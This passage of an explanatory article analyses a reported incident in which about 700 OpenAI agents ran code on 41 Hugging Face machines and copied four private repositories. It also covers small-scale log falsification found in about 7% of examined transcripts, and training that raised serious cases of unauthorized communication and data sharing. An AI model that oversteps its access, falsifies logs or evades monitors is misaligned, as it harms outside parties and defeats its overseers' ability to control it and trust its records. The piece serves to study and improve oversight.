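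A single incident also can't establish a heavy tail, because a very large one could instead come from a thin-tailed process whose typical event had grown. Even the incident's size is unclear, because it could be measured by the 700 agents involved, the 41 Hugging Face machines on which they ran code, or the four private code repositories they copied.

The evidence is limited because the outside investigators had six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of the incident, and did not check OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. The two reports also give different impressions of the logs. The investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, while OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw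 affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedies address the causes. The answers would help distinguish a configuration error from a weakness that training created.

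### When the average hides the severe cases

HOT would predict that hardening makes misbehaviour rarer on average but leaves rare, severe acts in place. OpenAI found a related pattern when it reviewed one of the training runs behind the attack. The overall rate at which agents communicated without permission stayed roughly constant during the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

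A developer who tracked only the total number of violations would have seen no change. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 violations are serious at first and 50 later, and that a serious one does 100 times as much harm as a minor one. Total harm then roughly triples if the number of violations stays the same.

OpenAI attributes the rise to training that reinforced the behaviour in rare cases, not to hardening that had moved the risk elsewhere. The data come from a single run, and OpenAI identified and graded the cases itself, after the attack had shown its reviewers what to look for. The large improvement under production conditions doesn't test HOT's prediction either, because it measures how often models compromise infrastructure, not how much damage the remaining cases do. A developer could test the prediction by publishing the number of violations at each severity level before and after a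 round of hardening. OpenAI has searched millions of past runs for signs of misbehaviour and its severity, so it may already have much of the data.
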